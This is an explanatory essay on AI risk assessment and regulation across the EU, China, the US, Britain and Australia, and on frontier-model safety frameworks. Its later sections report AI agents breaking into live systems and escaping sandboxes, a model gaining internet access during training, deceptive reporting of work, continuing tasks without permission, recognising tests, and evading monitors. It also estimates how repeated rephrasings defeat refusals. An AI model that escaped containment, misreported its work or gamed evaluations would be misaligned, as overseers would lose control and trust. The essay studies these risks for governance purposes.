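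prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* draft on cybersecurity, supports the part of Article 15 that deals with attacks. It covers tampering with training data or with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each, the provider considers how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. The doctored training images and the printed pattern on the vests would both fall within its scope. A labelling contractor's stolen password would mostly be a matter for ordinary cybersecurity standards, which the draft leaves in place.

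The drafters state that providers can't eliminate every cybersecurity risk. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because defences change quickly, but under self-assessment the provider also decides whether its justification is good enough.

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, and the risk management draft, prEN 18228, also differ in whose losses they cover. A note in prEN 18282 connects cybersecurity risk with harm to an organisation, whereas prEN 18228 excludes risks to organisations. The theft of the camera model could therefore be a serious cybersecurity risk for the company but hardly matter in the risk management assessment, unless the thief could use the model to find ways of injuring workers. A company that moves a figure from one assessment to the other should say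 whose loss the figure represents.

EN 18286, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* standard on quality management, covers how the provider assigns responsibilities, manages data and changes, and reports serious incidents. The October 2025 draft gives an AI system developed in-house and deployed for internal use as an example of a system put into service. The robot company therefore couldn't avoid the Act's duties by using a high-risk robot only in its own storeroom.

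### China's pass rates

China requires a security assessment before the release of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The requirement comes from interim measures that took effect in August 2023, which cover services for the public in mainland China but not models that a company uses only internally. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. It then files the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can examine the service before accepting the filing.

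A national committee on cybersecurity standards set out how to do the assessment in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), known as TC260-003. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard with the same general approach, replaced it in November 2025. The new standard is formally only recommended, but a provider that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it.

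TC260-003 lists 31 risks. They include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of business secrets, violations of privacy and seriously inaccurate answers. Unlike the EU's Article 9, it gives minimum sample sizes and pass rates:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
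| Training data, with software | 10% of all items | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last row matters because a service could otherwise pass the refusal test by refusing everything.

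The pass rate applies to the whole sample, so a service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers to the 1,000 test questions. If the questions are spread evenly over the 31 risks, each risk gets about 32. A service could then fail every question on three risks, such as privacy, discrimination by sex and discrimination by age, and still pass.

The test questions are more provocative than most real ones, so a 90% minimum pass rate doesn't mean that one ordinary answer in ten is unacceptable. Suppose a service gets a million questions a day and one in 1,000 resembles a test question. At the minimum pass rate, it would give about 100 unacceptable answers a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the answers are rude jokes or instructions for making a poison, but a single pass rate counts both the same.

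The result also depends on luck. A service that gives acceptable answers to 89% of such questions in the long run should fail, but it has about a 17% chance of scoring at least 900 out of 1,000. If the provider ran the test five times with new random samples and reported only the best result, the chance would rise to about 60%. An assessor could guard against this by requiring a record of every attempt, or by setting the pass mark somewhat higher than the rate it wants to guarantee.

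The refusal test allows up to 15 answers to 300 questions that the service should refuse, a failure rate of 5%. If each new wording of a question has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a determined user learns from each refusal, so the true number may well be lower.

If 98% of the items in a training set of a billion were acceptable, the set would still contain 20 million unacceptable ones. Most of these might have no noticeable effect on the model, but a saboteur could need far fewer than 20 million to make it fail on a few chosen inputs.

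A 90% pass rate would be far too low for the warehouse robot. A camera model that missed one person in ten would miss 20 people a day, and with a sensor that fails once in 500 cases, the robot would hit somebody about every 25 days. The Chinese figures suit a service that typically fails by producing a bad sentence. Their advantage is that outsiders can see exactly what a pass means and criticise it. Under the EU's Act, the comparable figure may be one that the provider chose and only authorities can ask to see.

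### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and they must follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of these risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require an audit, so a company can report that no outsider took part. It also doesn't set a level of risk above which a company may not release a model. The state can fine a company for breaking its own published rules, which may encourage companies to write rules that are easy to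 keep.

SB 53 covers property damage only when it is catastrophic. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Even if the robot crushed stock every day, the damage would fall far below this threshold. Unlike China's measures, the law covers internal use, requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models.

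New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework but doesn't require an outside audit before release. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Faster reports don't prevent a bad release, but they can help the state limit the damage.

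California has begun to move towards outside checks. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom also presented recommendations, which are not law. Under them, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order the shutdown of a model in an emergency.

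### Proposals in Britain and Australia

Britain has no law on releasing frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests some of them, but only with the developers' cooperation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor any action when the developer and the institute disagree about its safety.

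The committee lists ten gaps, including undefined limits on acceptable risk, no independent verification of safety claims, no requirement for evidence of safety before release and no power to stop a release. It wants ministers who answer to Parliament to decide what risks society should accept. This goes further than the European approach, where the provider sets the criteria. It would still be hard to turn a political decision about acceptable risk into a number of collisions or unacceptable answers, but voters could hold someone responsible for the decision.

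The committee calls for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator could require independent verification, pause risky training and tests, prohibit a deployment or suspend a service. The committee also wants safeguards to apply during development. This makes sense because AI agents have broken out of test environments, and an assessment just before public release would come too late to prevent such incidents.

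Another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already proposed a broader law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report looks at harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unjustified disciplinary action against workers. The committee objects that developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks. It recommends a body with the power to test new systems before they reach the market and to withdraw risky ones.

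Australia's proposal followed an incident in that country. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government had already announced national AI standards in July. The specific rules in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* concern large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply and use water efficiently.

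On 10 November the government added safety duties to its planned AI legislation. Frontier AI companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework and respond to new standards. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the announcement came without draft legislation, a start date or thresholds for deciding which models count. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, published before the safety duties were added, reported that the government expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027.

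An Australian parliamentary committee has since suggested in its final report that independent evaluators work inside a developer with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Developers that train their models abroad could meet the evaluation requirement through AI safety institutes in other countries. The committee also wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must report about possible unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently. This might encourage honest reporting, but a company could also report early to make a later case against it harder to prove.

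### Should providers assess themselves?

Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and the provider knows the system best. The robot company has the training images, the records of near misses and the engineers who remember why they chose a one-metre sensor. An outsider would need weeks to learn what they know. The company also retrains the camera model every month, so an outside body that took six weeks to assess each version would finish after the company had replaced it.

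There may also be too few competent outside testers. After the Australian announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people who test high-risk models would come from and how anyone would know they were capable. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, similarly object that a single British body might lack the specialist knowledge to understand how AI is used in fields as different as healthcare and legal services. A tester who knows language models well may not know how people work in a warehouse, for example that they kneel to cut plastic wrap.

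The objection to self-assessment is that the provider loses money if its system fails the assessment. Developers promised the British business committee that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law, the evidence also showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Former employees described commercial pressure, and contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from raising concerns. This undermines the argument that providers should assess their own systems because they know them best, since staff who know about a problem may not report it.

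Even some AI developers support outside checks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed principles for legislation that include independent evaluators, testing and auditing, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A large company can afford such checks more easily than a small competitor, so its support doesn't prove they are worth the cost for everyone.

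But an outside assessor can have a conflict of interest too. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual arrangement, each factory chose and paid its auditor. Under the new one, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Pollution is much easier to measure than the safety of an AI system, but an auditor who wants to be hired again faces the same temptation in both cases.

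An audit doesn't necessarily involve an outsider either. The draft of EN 18286 defines an audit as a systematic and independent process, but its notes allow an organisation to audit itself. A customer who hears that the robot was audited should ask who did it, who paid and whether they ran any tests.

An outside inspector doesn't have to repeat all the provider's work. Suppose the robot company reports a miss rate of one in 1,000, but the true rate is one in 100. An inspector who restaged 300 encounters chosen at random from the test plan would see at least two misses about 80% of the time. If the company's figure were correct, this would happen less than 4% of the time. So with a tenth of the original 3,000 trials, the inspector would have a good chance of catching a seriously understated miss rate. The inspector should also add some situations that aren't in the plan, since repeating the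 company's tests would still not include anyone kneeling.

This suggests letting the provider produce most of the evidence while someone it neither chooses nor pays checks a sample. For software that can do only minor and reversible harm, even this may not be worth the cost. Where one failure could injure many people or nobody could undo the release, it is hard to justify leaving the final decision to the company that profits from releasing the system. The EU's division doesn't follow this principle closely. A provider can assess its own hiring software, which could wrongly reject thousands of applicants before anyone notices a pattern. A lift or a medical device, however, often needs an outside check because older product laws already required one.

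## Risk assessment of frontier models

The robot company can base its risk assessment on the robot's intended purpose, which is to move pallets. The developer of a frontier model has no such specific purpose to start from. One customer uses the model to draft letters to tenants, another uses it to look for flaws in a bank's software, and a third builds it into a product the developer has never heard of. A list of every expected use would exclude almost nothing, and a short description such as "an assistant for office work" would be inaccurate as soon as the model went on sale.

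### Thresholds in place of purposes

Before testing a model, developers identify a capability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and decide what level of it would require stronger safeguards. If the model reaches that level, they are supposed to continue only with those safeguards in place. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described this approach in 2023, including being prepared to pause development or deployment if the safeguards are missing.

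A capability threshold measures a hazard, meaning the harm a model could do, not how likely anyone is to use it that way or how likely the model is to do it unprompted. This makes thresholds practical for a new model with no accident record. A model that completes a dangerous task in testing has the capability, but one that fails may have been given poor tools or too little time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that developers' policies include tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities, typically during training as well as before and after deployment.

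Developers also have to choose which capabilities get a threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for tracking a capability. The risk from it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI put others in a second group for further research, including acting autonomously for long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, and undermining safeguards. Nobody can enforce a threshold they can't measure, but a risk can be serious before good tests for it exist. Several of the incidents of 2026 looked more like the second group than the first.

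OpenAI has since proposed a more general kind of threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and want companies to show adequate safeguards before a model passes each limit. They argue that people could lose control even of a system that shares their intentions, if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. The limits would rest mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually came at position i, then over N pieces

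perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity is appealing because a single number could reveal progress in general, including progress towards dangers nobody has named. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reports that outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity might therefore work as an early warning, but a reassuring value would be very weak evidence that a model can't break into a computer.

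### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter is the closest thing the EU has to a procedure for assessing a frontier model.

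The developer first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit systemic risks. It then identifies the risks of the particular model. It must always assess four: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for others that the model's capabilities suggest. For each risk, it gathers evidence from research and from tests of the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates its likelihood and severity.

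Next the developer decides whether each risk, and the systemic risk overall, is acceptable. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a document on METR's website that follows the same steps, defines tiers of risk by what the model can do and sets out the measures each tier requires. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds measures and assesses it again. Under a later version of the framework, development, sale and use each go ahead only once the corresponding risk is acceptable, and safety margins reflect the uncertainty.

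Suppose a tier begins when a model can complete 50% of a set of attack tasks. If the testers think better tools could raise the model's score by 15 percentage points, a prudent developer would act as though the tier began at 35%. Such a margin is sensible because capability tests can show that a model has an ability more easily than they can rule it out, although the size of the margin is still a guess.

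The measures include safeguards on the model's behaviour and protection against theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards. The developer reports its assessment to the EU's AI Office when it puts the model on the market, monitors the model afterwards, and reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Under the code, independent evaluators should generally test the model too, with exceptions such as when the developer looks for qualified evaluators and finds none.

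The code is more specific than the rules for high-risk systems about which harms to consider, but each developer still defines its own risk tiers and explains why risk below them is acceptable. Developers that sign the code commit to a systematic process, but not to a common numerical limit on risk.

OpenAI explains how it follows the code and California's law in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. This covers the company's released models and, in some cases, internal use, where a model might get round human oversight. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its legal compliance and for the internal practices that go further. The Preparedness Framework leaves out persuasion, which the company handles through other policies, whereas the code makes manipulation one of the four risks that developers must assess.

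### What the developers' own frameworks require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes and needs safeguards during development as well. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

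Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case before releasing it. In September 2025 it extended this practice to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Anthropic used to have the firmest rule about pausing development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy tied each capability level to a set of safeguards, and the company promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

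Anthropic's new policy relies on disclosure. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of planned safety work, and senior executives and the board must approve big advances in capability. The policy also separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time.

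A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals don't, the dangerous capability arrives anyway, perhaps from someone less careful. But every company can make this argument. A fifth model adds little risk when four similar ones are already available, yet the five may all exist because each developer expected the other four to go ahead. The argument supports a common rule much better than it supports any one company's decision to continue.

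Companies also pause training for reasons other than a written commitment. OpenAI halted training several times in 2026, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as unrelated to any security incident.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model called Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that the model, released as GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the reasoning.

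A model meets the Critical cyber threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on a public benchmark that requires a model to exploit known security flaws. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore put together a new test of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test. In assessments led by human experts, Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

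This is strong evidence of skill, but a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, so the last step required judgement. OpenAI seems right to have taken it. If the company was wrong, it delayed a product and annoyed some customers, whereas the opposite mistake could have given anyone a powerful tool for attacks.

OpenAI then considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm. Malicious users might direct it at a target, or it might take harmful actions nobody had authorised. To guard against misuse, the company trained Astra to refuse more requests, added software that checks conversations for abuse, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. It would give the advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers at first, then to defenders in an access programme called Daybreak Blue. To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI trained the model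 to stay within its instructions and added monitors that read its reasoning and can stop its work.

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra before release. The Next Web reported some of its results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), and they look quite different from OpenAI's:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses requests designed to get past its cyber safeguards (OpenAI) | 59% | 91.5% |
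| Tries to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task (OpenAI, simulation) | 56% | 0% |
| Completes an attack on outside targets that nobody asked for (AISI, simulation) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The last two rows don't strictly contradict each other. OpenAI counted attempts and AISI counted completed attacks, so Astra's greater skill may explain part of the increase. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the software that detects abuse, and OpenAI also ran its simulation without active cyber safeguards. But a model that never attempted a break-in under one set of conditions completed attacks in more than a quarter of runs under another, so OpenAI's result of zero attempts applies to the tasks it tested and doesn't show how the model behaves in general.

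In the first row, about one in twelve of the disguised requests got past the model's own refusals, so much depends on whether the classifiers catch them. OpenAI judged that its safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is its framework's standard for release. That standard includes no figure comparable to the robot's one collision in 100,000 encounters.

### Anthropic's decisions

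Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on the same day. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both, Fable is available for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has a different level of safeguards and is available only to approved partners. A developer can therefore assess each combination of model, safeguards and users separately, much as engineers assess a machine in a particular setting, so a capability threshold doesn't have to lead to a single yes-or-no decision about release.

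For other models Anthropic argues by comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reasons that Opus 5 is less of a concern because it is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and because it showed no new worrying tendencies. (Alignment is the extent to which a model does what people intend.)

Comparing a new model with its predecessor saves work and is reasonable when the two differ only slightly, but it can miss risk that builds up over many models. If each model could be 20% riskier than the last without anyone noticing, the tenth successor could be about six times as risky as the original. A developer can guard against this by occasionally repeating the full assessment, or by comparing each model with the original as well as its predecessor.

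Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic disclosed that the model tried to escape from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. If real tasks provoked attempts as often as those tests did, a company running 1,000 agents on one task each could expect about 15, though ordinary tasks would probably provoke fewer. A threshold for what a model can do doesn't settle how much of a tendency to attempt escape should be tolerated.

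In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, because of its behaviour rather than a new level of ability. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and that it sometimes continued a task without asking permission.

### Who else gets to test

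AISI's figures for Astra show why outside testing is useful, but developers can decline it. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director explained in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The United States has its own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST.

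The policy lasted only weeks. The White House reversed it in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports. Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he didn't list them all, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He also conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology can't count on any arrangement to last.

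On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements allowing four private assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo's team of six will spend four months assessing four claims: that training didn't reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

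This design is welcome because a claim can fail on evidence that an ordinary test of a finished model would never reach. However, the terms could be stronger. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how such gaps affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements are good but fall short of Altman's earlier pledge of access like an employee's.

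### Harm before release

These tests come too late if a model causes harm while it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of its agents when hundreds of them, working in coordination, broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No customer had access to the agents, and an assessment due just before release would not yet have taken place.

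Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. But assessing a model against a capability threshold requires finding out what it can do at its worst, so testers have to remove the safeguards that normally restrict it. They are then running the most dangerous version of the model, and the isolation around the test has to prevent the harm that those safeguards would otherwise prevent.

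Besides the Hugging Face case, Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI staff used for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited use. An agent that works for many hours has more chances to do something unwanted than one that answers a single question.

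On 20 September another OpenAI model, this one still in training, got limited internet access through a gap in the company's restrictions. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese news site IT之家. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, Jaspreet Singh of Reuters reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

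These events show that a single risk assessment before deployment comes too late, even if deployment includes a company's internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how the model behaves, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. In later stages, it relies more on the model's alignment. Frontier models no longer have live internet access in training, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of the isolation so that people can find the gaps first.

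IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. That is quick for one slow agent, but 500 agents that each acted every five seconds would take 3,500 actions in that time. The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or an automated system gives the command, so how quickly the monitors notice a problem probably matters more than how quickly the model stops.

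### Safety cases for training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, not only to deploy. Safety cases traditionally concern deployment, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case for training instead concerns an unfinished system in a laboratory.

On 28 September, eight days after the second internet incident, OpenAI proposed such arguments in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants developers to be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this stage, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an ideal to work towards, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody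 predicted.

The guidelines start with training. If a model scores well by cheating, training will teach it to cheat, so developers should check the tasks for exploits, both with AI agents and by hand, and adjust the scoring to penalise them. They should also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automatic graders. Otherwise, a model that loses points for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing it down, and monitors would lose their best source of warning.

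The other technical measures concern containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes repeatedly testing the isolation by trying to break it, keeping records that agents can't alter, and setting up alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause the run. Senior staff, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, also have to approve the run. Dissenters can explain how it might go wrong. After an incident, OpenAI investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

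A developer can't show at the start of a training run what the model will be like at the end, but it can stop at intervals, examine the model, and argue that training can safely continue because the isolation will hold until the next stop. The intervals have to be short enough that the model can't become able to escape its isolation between stops, so setting them requires some idea of how fast capabilities change during a run.

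Mowshowitz would like the guidelines to count an attempt as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. This seems right, for the same reason the robot company counts each time its sensor stops the robot for a person the camera missed. He also doubts that carrying out the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently intelligent system. Approving a run is still a self-assessment, because the outside assessors have no veto.

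David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in the autumn, argues more broadly that the company relies on releasing systems and fixing what goes wrong, and that this guarantees periodic failures, Asianet Newsable reports. He would run a laboratory more like a nuclear power plant, with several independent protections, so that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's November plan also has several layers of protection. The disagreement is largely about whether to keep building more capable models before those layers have been shown to work.

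### Models that recognise tests

Robinson also argues that current tests can't guarantee how a model will behave after deployment. One reason is that a model may detect that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues examined this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, collected from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use.

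The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The models date from 2025, and more capable ones may well do better. The study shows that models can tell the difference when asked directly, but not that they think about it unasked or behave differently as a result.

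If a model does behave differently, the damage to the evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose it recognises a test with probability r and then always behaves well. When it thinks a situation is real, it misbehaves with probability p. It also mistakes real use for a test with probability f. Then

rate in tests = (1 − r)p
rate in use = (1 − f)p

so the rate in use is (1 − f)/(1 − r) times the rate in tests. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.2, that is eight times. By the 3/n rule, 300 tests without misbehaviour support a claim of less than 1% in tests, but only less than 8% in use. If the model recognises every test, r is 1 and no number of clean tests says anything about use.

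The developer would need eight times as many tests of the same kind to support the original claim. It would also have to know r and f, which are hard to measure because a model needn't reveal what it has noticed. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set levels of recognition at which work must stop. This rule is useful, but its value depends on detecting recognition. Developers can easily count the cases where a model writes "this looks like a test" in its reasoning, but if a model learned not to write this, the count would fall and look like an improvement even if the model still recognised tests.

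Capability tests have the same problem in reverse, because a model could fail on purpose to seem harmless. Deliberate failure can't explain Astra's hacking results, since Astra did find the flaws. Its record of never attempting a break-in in OpenAI's simulation is less reliable, because it might have recognized the traps.

Apollo's third claim is that models haven't tried to work against their developers during internal use. The evidence comes from real work, so the claim depends on whether the monitors would have caught an attempt, not on whether a staged test is convincing. The company can check this by having people or other models plant attempts and counting how many the monitors miss.

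## What adaptability means and how it is measured

Conditions keep changing after a system is released. For example, a warehouse may get new lamps, and its staff may get new uniforms. Whether a robot working there stays safe through such changes depends on its adaptability, a term with at least four meanings.

### Four meanings of adaptability

*ISO/IEC 25059*, an international standard that defines terms for the quality of AI systems, defines "functional adaptability" as the degree to which a system can accurately learn from data, or from the results of its earlier actions, and use what it learned in later predictions. The camera model has this quality if it learns from each month's images what the new uniforms look like.

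A system can also change its configuration during operation without learning anything. The robot might switch to a second camera model when the lights go down, or halve its speed when there is dust in the air. A draft second edition of the standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), counts a system that switches between models in response to events as functionally adaptive, so the term covers both learning and switching. The distinction is still useful because engineers can test every configuration of a switching system before release, but not the models that a learning system will produce later.

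Adaptability can also mean that a system keeps meeting its requirements, by whatever means, when its data, tasks or surroundings change. For example, the robot's proximity sensor makes it stop for a person in any uniform.

The American College's *Adaptable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a paper by Azish Filabi, who directs a centre for ethics in financial services, and several co-authors. They call a system adaptable if it stays helpful and harmless as society's understanding of those two ideas changes. They discuss techniques such as editing a trained model directly or letting it look up documents before it answers, and acknowledge that both are still limited. If people came to see all-day filming at work as an intrusion, for example, the warehouse robot would be adaptable in this sense if the company could replace its camera with a sensor that records no faces. The camera's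 miss rate doesn't measure whether the company could make that change.

A system can do well in one of these respects and badly in another. The proximity sensor works whatever uniform people wear, but it doesn't learn. The camera model learns from new images every month, yet it could miss more people afterwards, perhaps because most of that month's images came from one quiet aisle.

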